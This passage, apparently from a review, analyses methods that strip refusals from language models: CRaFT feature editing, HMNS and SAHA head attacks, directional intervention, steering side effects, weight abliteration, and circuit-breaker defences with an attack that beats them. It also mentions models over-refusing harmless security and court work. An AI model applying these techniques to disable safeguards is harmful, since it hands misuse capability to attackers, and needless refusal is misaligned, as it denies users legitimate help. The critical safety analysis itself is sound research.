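Kim and colleagues used this idea in *CRaFT*, their April 2026 method for choosing which refusal feature to change. They used borderline prompts, harmful requests for which the model has a substantial probability of starting its reply with a refusal and a substantial probability of starting with agreement. Both possibilities then appear in the same graph, so differences in topic or style between harmful and harmless prompts can't mislead the search.

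They compared four ways of choosing a single feature in Gemma 3 1B, on the requests from JailbreakBench:

| How they chose the feature | Unsafe answers | Quality (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 5% | 0.42 |
| Activity, harmful against harmless prompts | 3% | 0.41 |
| Activity, borderline prompts | 5% | 0.42 |
| Influence, harmful against harmless prompts | 34% | 0.67 |
| Influence, borderline prompts (CRaFT) | 52% | 2.57 |

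Changing the most influential features had a useful effect, but changing the most active ones did not. This comparison is the paper's best evidence because the rest of the method stayed the same. The influential features tended to be in earlier layers. Features in later layers may reflect a refusal that earlier layers have already determined.

In their comparison with other attacks, averaged over four sets of requests, Kim and colleagues also included two methods based on autoencoder features:

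| Method | Unsafe answers | Quality (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.7% | 0.53 |
| Best prompt-level attack | 13.1% | 1.19 |
| Steering with autoencoder features | 8.0% | 0.68 |
| Removing the refusal direction | 33.9% | 0.60 |
| Removing autoencoder features | 41.4% | 1.37 |
| CRaFT | 48.2% | 2.50 |

CRaFT's headline improvement, "from 6.7% to 48.2%", is measured against no attack, though one passage in the paper presents it as an advantage over choosing features by activity. The strongest rival, which removes autoencoder features, reached 41.4%. Most of CRaFT's lead over this rival comes from one of the four sets, SorryBench, where CRaFT scored 43.6% and the rival 19.6%. On the other three sets, the two methods were within four percentage points of each other. The rival also ranks its features partly by their estimated effect on the output, not by activity alone.

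CRaFT's advantage in quality is more convincing, since removing the refusal direction scored only 0.60 out of 5 and removing autoencoder features 1.37. A classifier can be too generous in labelling answers unsafe. In one example from feature removal, the answer labelled unsafe only repeated that a chain reaction is a chain reaction.

Direction removal may also work better than it did here, because Kim and colleagues may have used a poor direction. No direction in this small model met the original selection rules, so they loosened one rule and dropped another, the requirement that adding the direction should cause refusals. All of these results also come from this one model, the only one for which they had a suitable transcoder.

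### A few critical parts or many redundant ones

CRaFT gets harmful answers to almost half of the requests by giving one feature a negative value rather than setting it to zero. The negative value pushes the model away from refusing, and a strong enough push could overcome many other parts that are still working. The result therefore doesn't prove that refusal depends on a single critical part.

The evidence for critical parts and the evidence for redundancy can fit together, because refusal can be spread over many heads and still be defeated by a single edit. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to the activations along the refusal direction, and the model refuses if the total is above 5. Removing any one head leaves 9, so the model still refuses, and every head scores zero when heads are tested one at a time. Removing the direction deletes what all ten heads have written and leaves 0, so the model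 complies. Changing one head so that it adds −5 leaves 4, and the model also complies.

Real models seem to work roughly this way, with many contributors writing to a shared signal. That would explain why the sweep of 336 heads found nothing in a small Qwen model, even though removing one direction works on many other models. It also fits the finding that the mixed direction overturned most refusals across 11 categories.

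The example is too simple in other ways. The dormant features suggest that some contributors start working only when others fail. Refusals of tool use rely partly on different neurons, and the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues report would mean there is more than one shared signal. Redundancy also seems to vary between models, since Prakash and colleagues needed 110 features for Llama and over 2,500 for Gemma, and had less success with Gemma.

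Removing heads or features in steadily larger groups would show how much redundancy there is, provided that the experimenters also check whether the model can still do harmless tasks. If refusal failed suddenly at a certain group size, that would suggest that backups had run out, while a gradual decline would suggest that many heads or features each contribute a little. Adding redundancy by training more heads to support refusal would help against the loss of individual heads, but would do little against direction removal if the new heads wrote along the same direction as the old ones.

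## Attacks that alter the model's activations as it runs

Removing a refusal direction is the simplest way to jailbreak a model through its activations. Three papers from 2026 describe more elaborate methods and report success rates of about 80% to 99% on harmful requests. They also test whether refusal depends on a small group of attention heads and whether recognising harm and refusing are separate steps.

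### What the methods change

Pramanik and colleagues presented Head-Masked Nullspace Steering (HMNS) at ICLR 2026. For each request, HMNS finds the attention heads that most affect the model's prediction of the next word. It silences those heads and adds a random push to the residual stream, using only directions in which the silenced heads can't write (the "nullspace"). If the residual stream had only three numbers and the silenced heads could write only to the first two, the push would change only the third.

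The paper proves that the silenced heads can't cancel the push. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a silenced head produces no output and so couldn't cancel a push in any direction. The rest of the model can still counteract the push, as Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge.

HMNS scores heads by how strongly they affect the next word, whether or not they are involved in refusal, and the push has no particular target. The reasoning is that when a model is about to refuse, the heads that determine its next word are probably producing the refusal, so disrupting them should lead to a different answer. If an attempt fails, HMNS selects heads again and tries another push.

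In *Depth Charge*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) look for attention heads related to safety. Their method, SAHA (Safety Attention Head Attack), trains a probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A head counts as important if the probe becomes less accurate without it. SAHA then shifts the outputs of the important heads just far enough for the probe to classify a harmful request as harmless. This works only if the shift that changes the probe's classification also makes the model treat the request as harmless.

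The third attack works on directions instead of heads. In *Differentiated Directional Intervention* (AAAI 2026), Zhang and Sun argue that a single refusal direction combines two processes, detecting harm and carrying out the refusal. Their attack weakens a separate direction for each process.

### What HMNS achieved

Pramanik and colleagues tested HMNS on three open-weight models with requests from AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. It usually beat the best prompt-level attack by about 5 to 6 percentage points. On Llama 2 7B with AdvBench requests, for example, HMNS succeeded 98% of the time and the prompt-level attack 92%, with GPT-4o as the grader. When GPT-5 graded the same answers, the rates were 93% and 87%. HMNS needed about two queries per success, while the prompt-level attack needed seven or eight.

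The researchers then added six defences, one at a time. Some rewrite or scramble the prompt, some add protective text, and one changes how the model chooses its words. HMNS succeeded on an average of 55.8% of AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B across the six defences, compared with 49.3% for the best prompt-level attack. With GPT-5 as the judge, the averages were 39.8% and 35.5%.

### How much the choice of heads matters

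Pramanik and colleagues conclude that safety training concentrates refusal in a small set of heads that an attacker can locate. They tested this by removing or randomising parts of HMNS on Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft:

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 96.8% |
| Push, with no heads silenced | 89.5% |
| Chosen heads silenced, with no push | 87.9% |
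| Chosen heads silenced, with an unrestricted random push | 82.7% |
| Random heads silenced, with a push | 81.4% |

Silencing the chosen heads added about 15 points compared with silencing random ones. But the attack still broke four out of five refusals with random heads silenced, so most of the effect doesn't depend on finding the right heads. Silencing random heads did worse than silencing none, and silencing the chosen heads added only about seven points over silencing none.

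The success of the random version of HMNS is surprising, because when Prakash and colleagues removed random features from Llama 3.1 8B, they didn't jailbreak it on any request. Repeated attempts probably don't explain the difference, since the random version needed only 2.2 queries on average. Phi-3's refusals may be unusually fragile, or the judges may have counted too many responses as successful jailbreaks.

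The result for the unrestricted push is also hard to explain. With only a few heads silenced, a random push already lies mostly in directions where those heads can't write, so the restriction should change it only slightly. Yet dropping the restriction lowered the attack's success rate by 14 points, to below the rate with no push. The unrestricted push may also have been a different size, in which case the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

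SAHA's results also provide little support for the idea that a small set of heads is critical. The attack's success rose steadily as it altered a larger share of the heads. On Llama 3.1 8B, it had limited success until it altered nearly half of them, although Wu and colleagues conclude that a "minimal subset" is enough. They also tried a simpler selection rule, which ranked each head by how well it alone predicted safety. Across three models and two sets of requests, the simpler rule did between seven points worse and one point better than SAHA's own.

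Wu and colleagues also claim that deeper layers are more vulnerable. But in two of their three models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen1.5, the heads they identified as critical were concentrated fairly early in the network.

These results fit the picture of many heads contributing to a shared refusal signal. Some contribute more than others, which would give a carefully chosen set an advantage over a random one. The researchers attributed about 55% of HMNS's failures, the largest share, to safety being distributed across the model. The heads that mattered most also changed between attempts, with about two thirds of the top group remaining by the fourth. That makes it harder to use the attack to show developers which parts of a model to strengthen, as Jha proposes.

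### Whether harm and refusal need separate treatment

Zhang and Sun's main evidence for two processes comes from weakening each direction by itself in Llama 2 7B:

| Direction weakened | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harm detection only | 11.3% | 35% |
| Refusal only | 1.3% | 73% |
| Both | 96.0% | 92% |

On AdvBench, neither change has much effect alone, but on HarmBench, weakening only the refusal direction produces most of the combined effect. The paper shows that the combination works better, but not that a successful jailbreak has to target both directions. Zhang and Sun also tuned the strengths of the two changes to maximise success. If they reused those strengths when testing each change alone, either might have done better with its own tuning.

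The names of the directions are also open to question. Zhang and Sun found the harm direction by comparing harmful requests with everyday instructions, and the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones that had nearly the same wording. The second comparison removes more differences in topic, but both compare harmful with harmless requests, so neither isolates refusal. Isolating it would require comparing requests the model refuses with equally harmful ones it answers.

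Another of the paper's findings suggests that the two directions overlap. The attack first removes some of the activation's component along the refusal direction and then subtracts a fixed amount of the harm direction. Zhang and Sun report that reversing these steps reduced success to 2.1%. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, $\hat d$ is the harm direction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the two changes, the results of the two orders differ by

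$$\alpha\beta\,(\hat d\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

If the directions were at right angles, $\hat d\cdot\hat r$ would be zero and the order wouldn't matter. The order mattered a great deal, so the directions must overlap, though a small overlap could be enough if the strengths were large. The two processes could still be distinct, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* argues on better evidence, but Zhang and Sun's directions don't separate them cleanly.

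### Comparing attacks that need different access

HMNS's lead over prompt-level attacks has limited practical value, because hardly anyone has to choose between the two. Anyone who can silence a model's attention heads can usually also remove the refusal direction or edit the weights so that the model stops refusing permanently. Whether HMNS is worth using depends on how it compares with those alternatives.

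Pramanik and colleagues don't report a comparison between HMNS and direction removal. In an appendix, they report that two simpler steering methods did less well than HMNS. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, CRaFT outperformed direction removal and two methods based on autoencoder features. This is closer to the comparison missing for HMNS, though it covers only one small model.

Zhang and Sun compare their attack with direction removal, and the gap between the two depends heavily on the prompt format. On Llama 2 7B with HarmBench requests and the official format, their attack succeeded 91.8% of the time and direction removal 22.6%. With a simplified format, the rates were 93.0% and 79.9%. Most of the 69-point gap therefore came from the official format, with which direction removal works poorly in this model.

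Zhang and Sun's comparison on Qwen 7B, 83.4% against 79.2%, may be between two different models. The 79.2% matches a figure that Arditi and colleagues published for the first generation of Qwen, but Zhang and Sun list Qwen2.5 among the models they tested. They took some of their baseline figures from earlier papers, so the judges may have differed too.

The tests with defences have a similar problem, since someone who can change a model's activations can usually switch off the defences too. The 55.8% figure applies to an attacker who controls the model's internals but has to leave its outer defences running. A developer might study that case deliberately, but someone who downloads the model doesn't face that restriction.

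The query counts favour HMNS because they leave out most of its computation, the roughly 32 additional model runs per success that it uses to find influential heads. To correct for this, Pramanik and colleagues estimate the total computation per success on their 70-billion-parameter model at 0.53 trillion operations for HMNS, 0.62 trillion for the best prompt-level attack and 0.44 trillion for a weaker one. In one appendix, however, they state that HMNS uses more computation than the prompt-level attacks, and that these attacks can slightly outperform it on a tight budget.

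The absolute figures also look far too low. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 140 billion for a model of this size. At that rate, 0.53 trillion operations would cover fewer than four tokens, but the figure is meant to cover 32 readings of a prompt and a written answer.

It is unclear whether the researchers used the base or the chat version of LLaMA-3.1-70B. They link to the base version and use its name, although they give the full chat or instruct names of the other two models. However, their example shows the unaltered model refusing with a standard apology, as a chat model would. If they used the base version, the 99% success rate on AdvBench is weak evidence about safety training, because that version had none. The result for Llama 2 7B doesn't have this problem, and the researchers report similar margins on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5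 14B. But all these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not carry over to newer ones.

One of the rival attacks, PrisonBreak, also seems to be mislabelled. Pramanik and colleagues describe it as a prompt-level attack that gets past filters through multi-step reasoning. But its title in their own reference list refers to jailbreaking models with "fewer than twenty-five targeted bit-flips", which means corrupting individual bits of the stored weights. They report that it succeeded on 77.3% of AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B after an average of 11.7 queries, but an attack that corrupts weights has no obvious need for repeated queries. This mismatch makes it hard to know what the researchers ran. HMNS's headline margin doesn't depend on PrisonBreak, which wasn't the strongest rival.

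Some of the paper's results also conflict. For Phi-3 with AdvBench requests, HMNS has an average success rate of 57.3% under the six defences in the main results, but between 93.8% and 95.6% under each of them in an appendix. On the 70-billion-parameter model, HMNS beat the best prompt-level attack by exactly 6.0 points in all 12 comparisons, covering six defences and two judges. This needs an explanation, because separate measurements would normally vary a little. Until someone reproduces the results, the safest reading is that HMNS can break refusals in these models, but that there is no reliable estimate of how much better it is than the alternatives.

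The judging also has weaknesses. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were given only the model's answer, not the request, so they couldn't assess whether a harmful-sounding answer addressed the question. The reply that the paper presents as an example of success rambles about a kidnapping and would be of little use to anyone.

Wu and colleagues measured relevance by comparing the meaning of each answer with that of the request, so a refusal that stays on topic can also score well. On one set of requests, Llama 3.1 scored 0.84 for relevance with no attack, when only 1% of its answers were unsafe. Under SAHA, 87% were unsafe and the score was still 0.84. The measure can detect off-topic answers, but it can't show whether the model gave useful ones.

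### When steering weakens refusals by accident

Developers can also weaken refusals without meaning to. Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change a trait, such as how readily it agrees with the user. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such vectors affect safety. They made each vector by averaging the differences in activations between paired answers to the same question, one showing the trait and the other its opposite.

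They steered six open-weight models while giving them the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They also combined steering with two simple prompt-level attacks, one that forbids refusal language and one that tells the model to begin its answer with a particular sentence. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

In the most striking case, steering Qwen2.5 14B towards "self-awareness", a trait with no obvious connection to refusal, raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42% with no jailbreak prompt. Adding a simple prompt-level attack brought the rate to 80%. Steering accounted for only part of the increase from 4% to 80%. The largest rise from steering anywhere in the study was 57 points, so the prompt-level attack would have succeeded at least 23% of the time on the unsteered model.

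Most effects were smaller. Steering typically changed the success rate by less than 15 points in either direction without a jailbreak prompt, though some vectors raised it by more than 30 points when combined with one. Vectors for openness and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, generally made attacks easier. Other vectors, including one for coordinating with other AI systems, made attacks harder, so a trait's name is a poor guide to its effect on safety.

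The vectors' overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide to their effect on attack success. Vectors that pointed partly against this direction tended to make attacks more successful, while those that pointed partly along it tended to make them less successful. In Qwen2.5 32B, a 0.1 decrease in cosine similarity was associated with a rise of about 19 points in attack success for each unit of steering strength. This relationship comes from the attack that dictates the opening sentence, which Li and colleagues chose for their main analysis because it showed the clearest effect.

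If the overlap causes the damage, removing it from the steering vector should prevent most of the damage. Li and colleagues tried this by subtracting the vector's component along the refusal direction before using it.

The table shows how well the overlap predicted each vector's effect, and how much steering changed the attack success rate on average before and after the removal. All figures are for the attack that dictates the opening sentence.

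| Model | Variation explained by overlap | Average change before | Average change after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91% | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88% | 12.7 | 10.2 |

The overlap predicts most of the variation in five of the six models, yet removing the overlapping component prevents only about 15% to 25% of the effect in those models. Both results make sense if refusal involves several directions. A vector that opposes one direction may tend to oppose the others too, so its overlap with any one of them predicts the total effect, but removing that component leaves the rest. Li and colleagues favour this explanation, but also suggest that later layers may recreate the component after it is removed.

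Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable to this problem. The evidence from the Qwen models is mixed, since the average change was greatest at 14 billion parameters and smaller at 32 billion. But the attack barely affected the smallest model, so a developer who tests a steering vector on a small model could easily miss a problem in a larger one.

### Steering a model that customers use

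An attacker has to control the running model to use HMNS. But if a developer steers a deployed model and accidentally weakens its safeguards, a customer may need only a simple prompt to exploit the change.

The developer should therefore repeat the refusal tests for every steering vector, at every strength customers will encounter, on the model they will use. The tests should include simple jailbreak prompts as well as plain harmful requests, because steering often did far more damage when combined with an attack. Measuring the overlap with the refusal direction is an easy way to find the riskiest vectors early. Removing the overlap may help, but the developer should then retest the model, since most of the effect usually remained.

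These tests also need to include harmless requests. In the Qwen models, a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights made jailbreaks less successful but sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. A developer who measured only attack success would have recorded that as an improvement in safety.

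## Removing refusals permanently from open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit its weights once so that it stops refusing. The change carries over to every copy, and the edited model runs in ordinary software.

### From a temporary edit to a permanent one

Each component of a model writes to the residual stream through fixed weights, which can be permanently edited so that no component can write along the refusal direction. This edit is mathematically equivalent to deleting the direction from the stream at run time, because the stream contains only what the components write to it. According to *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026), someone publishing as FailSpy named the permanent edit "abliteration" in 2024, combining "ablation" and "obliteration".

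The word "abliteration" now covers a wider group of methods. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) describes a newer one, in which a program searches for weight changes that make the model handle harmful requests more like harmless ones. This method doesn't use a refusal direction.

### Abliteration and harmful fine-tuning

People could already remove refusals by fine-tuning a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, reviews both methods in *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in a journal published at West Point. He cites a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on one graphics card, for under $200, cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1%.

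Fine-tuning and abliteration differ most clearly in the data they need. Fine-tuning requires someone to write or collect harmful answers for the model to imitate, while abliteration needs only prompts. Hadley writes that abliteration takes no training data, which is true in that nobody trains the model on examples, but the usual method still compares a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts.

Neither abliteration nor fine-tuning is clearly cheaper. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* describes abliteration as cheap and able to run on a single graphics card, while Hadley calls fine-tuning the cheapest route because the ten-example attack on a commercial model cost only a few dollars. Both are cheap enough that convenience probably matters more than cost.

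It is less clear which method damages the model's abilities more. Direction removal did little harm in Arditi and colleagues' tests, apart from lowering TruthfulQA scores. Hadley warns that stripped models can behave quite differently from the originals, and that the effect on the very largest models is uncertain. The damage from fine-tuning depends on the examples and the length of training. A fair comparison would apply each method to a separate copy of the same model until both copies refused equally rarely, then run the same tests on both. Fine-tuning can also teach a model things it didn't know, whereas direction removal can only make it more willing to use what it already has.

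Two models called "abliterated" may also differ greatly in how often they comply with harmful requests. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) compared two edited versions of one model on HarmBench. The original model complied with 14.5% of the harmful requests, the researchers' own edited version with 55.5%, and an edited version found online with 82.5%.

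Some edited models may refuse more often than their makers realise. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a comparison in which a search for refusal phrases found three to five refusals per 100 prompts, while a language model acting as judge found more than 33. Nobody has reviewed that comparison, but it fits the earlier evidence that phrase matching is unreliable. The paper also examines four recent models and concludes that newer models do "not uniformly" resist abliteration better than their predecessors.

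### What internal research adds for someone with the weights

Someone who has a model's weights and only wants it to stop refusing has little use for the more elaborate attacks that Pramanik and colleagues or Wu and colleagues describe. Once the weights are edited, the model runs without special software and needs no new search for each request.

Research on model internals has mainly made it more convenient to remove refusals from open-weight models. It eliminated the need for harmful training data and produced a procedure simple enough to automate. Better methods might also leave more of the model's ability intact, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest for one small model.

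Researchers and evaluators have more reason to prefer a temporary change. They can switch it on and off for the same request, vary its strength and see which answers it affects, without creating a permanently altered model that could leak.

### From 600 models to over 6,000

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. They outnumbered models whose makers had removed the safeguards in other ways, according to the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research group funded by the US Department of Homeland Security.

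These numbers measure supply better than use. The same original model can appear many times in different sizes and versions, and a listing doesn't show how many people run the model or what they ask it. Still, a tenfold rise in about two years is hard to explain unless removing refusals has become much easier.

NPR attributes much of the change to automation. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that removing safeguards once took a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that a person with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. NPR reports that it can take just a few minutes. The laptop claim can only be true of small models, since large ones don't fit on such a machine. But Hadley reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open models within days of their release, and that researchers have demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2,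 a Chinese model with a trillion parameters.

Evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal, because people run the models privately and nobody else sees the conversations. NPR describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. It also describes a cybercrime forum where one user recommended an abliteration program to another who wanted help with scam calls. Several people on X said they used abliterated models to write pornography.

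Hadley's organisation tested 27 models on requests related to terrorism, asking each question once and using no jailbreak. Two of the models were versions that other people had published with refusals removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Someone with a plausible story could also get a good deal of help from the unmodified models. Full refusals made up only 57% of all responses in the test, and changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%.

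### What a developer loses by publishing the weights

A company that runs its own model has several ways to limit misuse besides training it to refuse. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists the ones that depend on controlling access:

| Safeguard | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Monitoring conversations for misuse | The developer can't see what people do on their own machines |
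| Classifiers that block requests or answers | Whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Banning users | Nobody needs an account |
| Fixing weaknesses after release | People can keep using the old version |
| Withdrawing the model | Existing copies stay in circulation |

An open model's weights include its refusal training, but the institute notes that people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily, so the same weakness matters more in an open model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that a closed developer can patch universal jailbreaks like the ones FAR.AI found.

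Some companies publish separate safety classifiers to run alongside open models. These help businesses that want to protect their customers, but they don't stop someone who runs a model because it won't refuse.

Publishing the weights also has benefits. The AI Security Institute notes that organisations can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or retire it. Hadley, who wants stricter controls on releases, says he isn't arguing against open models.

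### How far open models trail closed ones

Removing refusals from open-weight models would matter less if those models were years behind closed ones. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure understates the gap in capability.

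The estimated lag is somewhat longer for hacking. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short technical tasks and a closed model from nearly seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The tests differ, so these figures don't show whether the gap has widened again since the summer.

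The lag gives defenders some time to prepare. If it holds, today's best closed capabilities will be available in about half a year without their current monitoring and classifiers. The institute warns against assuming that it will hold, because the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. GLM-5.3, released in August, scored where closed models had been six or seven months earlier, so on that measure open models hadn't yet matched the April advances.

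Open-weight models were already capable enough to cause harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. This cost about $1,000 for each of six releases.

Abliteration may add little in this area, however, because some open models rarely refuse hacking requests. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit SaferAI found that unmodified GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks on offensive hacking or on biology with potential for misuse. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused the AI Security Institute's tasks, the testers asked again. For models like these, the decision to publish the weights matters more than any later change to their refusals.

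Size still limits who can use the strongest models. Kimi K3, whose weights its developer published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer to run. Hadley calls this a logistical barrier that disappears as soon as someone with enough hardware offers a version with its refusals removed as a service.

### A company that sells access

A start-up in Palo Alto does something close to this. On 31 August 2026, it launched a version of GLM-5.3 with many of the usual refusals removed, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Customers can use the model through a web browser or connect their own software to it. SC Media, summarising a TechCrunch report, describes the release as the launch of the service, but Gizmodo calls the model the company's latest, so the company was probably selling access before then.

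The company says that it changed only refusal, and that the original model's reasoning and programming ability "carry over unchanged". Other researchers have measured side effects from removing refusal, so customers have reason to want test results before believing this. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, so the company has kept or added some limits.

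The company's case rests on security testing. A tester hired to find weaknesses in a hospital's network has to do much of what a criminal would do, and a model that refuses to write an attack can't help with that. The company's co-founder told TechCrunch that defenders need to "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. There is real demand for such models, since many customers complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about computer security and biology. Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, but it used the ordinary version of the model, so the episode supports open weights more than it supports abliteration.

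The study of criminal courts describes a legitimate reason to remove refusals. Court staff translate and summarise accounts of violence, and a model may refuse or soften the details. Abliteration eliminated refusals on a set of safe requests that sound dangerous and reduced the share of summaries that judges flagged as sanitised from 12.3% to 3.7%. Softening was too rare in translations (0.2%) for the judges to measure a change reliably. Abliteration also sharply increased compliance with harmful requests, which might be acceptable on a court's internal system but not in a public chatbot.

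Critics of the start-up mostly object to who else can use the service. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert cited by SC Media, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote on X that he was alarmed to see American companies selling dangerous capabilities without regulation. According to SC Media, the company lets customers add their own content filters and is working on ways to prevent violence, but has no robust identity checks.

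The lack of these checks seriously weakens the company's case. A hosted service can restore some of the safeguards that a developer gives up by publishing weights, because the host knows which accounts are active and can ban them. Professional testers usually have an employer and a client who has agreed to the test, so they could easily prove who they are. Checks wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a smaller stripped model, but they would limit access to models too large to run at home.

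Security firms disagree about whether they need abliterated models. Some value them for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

### The response in Washington and from hosting platforms

In late April 2026, NCITE and the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed-door demonstration for members of Congress. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste*, a Romanian article based on Politico's reporting, reports that the presenters asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, while the abliterated one gave detailed instructions. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how someone might kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

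The demonstration showed convincingly that the models would comply, but not that their quick answers were good. A fair test would also compare those answers with what the same person could find through a search engine. Even so, committee members felt more urgency about regulation afterwards, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. One of them, August Pfluger, called what he had seen "very scary".

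In June, Andy Ogles, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, warned in an opening statement that a foreign adversary could copy an American model, strip out its safeguards and release it to the world. He also said the committee had opened a joint investigation into the spread of Chinese AI models.

The White House has concentrated on closed models. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models before release. Gizmodo reported that the framework introduced in August exempted open-source models, and that no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, does test open models. It judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open model for hacking at its release, though well behind the strongest closed American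 ones. But testing a model after its weights are public can only inform people about the risk.

In May, the Financial Times reported on how quickly people could strip the safeguards from Meta's and Google's models. The law firm Akerman summarised the companies' responses. GitHub, where programmers share code, said it allows code that could be misused, because such code has educational value and benefits the security community overall. Google acknowledged that abliteration is a known problem for all open models. Meta declined to comment, but pointed to its policy of not releasing models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it has reduced that risk.

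Hosting platforms could restrict stripped models, but the developer of one popular abliteration program told NPR he was preparing to keep it available if they did. He objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone can discuss with their models, and argues that leaving unrestricted models only to the powerful would entrench their power.

Hadley would put more of the burden on developers and on companies that run models for others. He wants developers to try to remove their own model's refusals before publishing the weights, and to report the results. If removal is easy and the model is highly capable, he favours a restricted release or none. He knows of no major open-weight release that has included such a test. The test would cost little compared with training the model, and would let developers show whether tamper-resistant training works. Companies that host models without refusals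 at scale would have to check their customers.

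## Training refusals that survive internal attack

Ordinary safety training teaches an intact model to refuse, but it doesn't prepare the model for an attacker who removes the refusal direction. Since 2024, several groups have used research on refusal to train models that are harder to break this way.

A defence can do well against existing attacks and still fail against an attack designed for it, so the most informative tests come from attackers who know how the defence works. A defence for open-weight models also has to survive fine-tuning.

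### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to stop a model from finishing a harmful answer, whatever prompt led it to start one. Refusal training mostly affects whether the model begins to answer, so little prevents it from continuing once an attack gets past that point.

The name "circuit breaker" refers to the electrical safety device, not to circuits traced inside a model. The method changes whole activation vectors, and Zou and colleagues write that earlier attempts to remove harmful circuits were insufficient.

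They trained each model on two sets of text. One contained harmful answers, often without the requests that would have triggered a refusal. The other contained ordinary conversations that the model should handle as before. The training penalty compares the model's activations with those of a frozen copy of the original:

$$L = c_1 \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})\big) + c_2\,\lVert g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

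Here $h$ stands for activations on harmful text and $g$ for activations on ordinary text. The first part pushes harmful activations toward a right angle with their original direction. If the original activation is (3, 4), leaving it unchanged gives a penalty of 1, while moving it to (4, −3) gives a penalty of 0. The second part keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. The weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance between the two parts.

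Zou and colleagues tested the models with no attack and with nine kinds of attack, including one that changed activations along a refusal direction. Average compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3 8B. Scores on general tests fell by less than 1%. The protection varied by topic, and *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* reports that it depended largely on how closely the test requests resembled the kinds of harm in the training data.

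Later tests weakened the claims made for circuit breakers. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) designed an attack for this defence, relevant mostly to open-weight models. It succeeded 100% of the time against both models, compared with 15.7% and 9.6% in the original evaluation.

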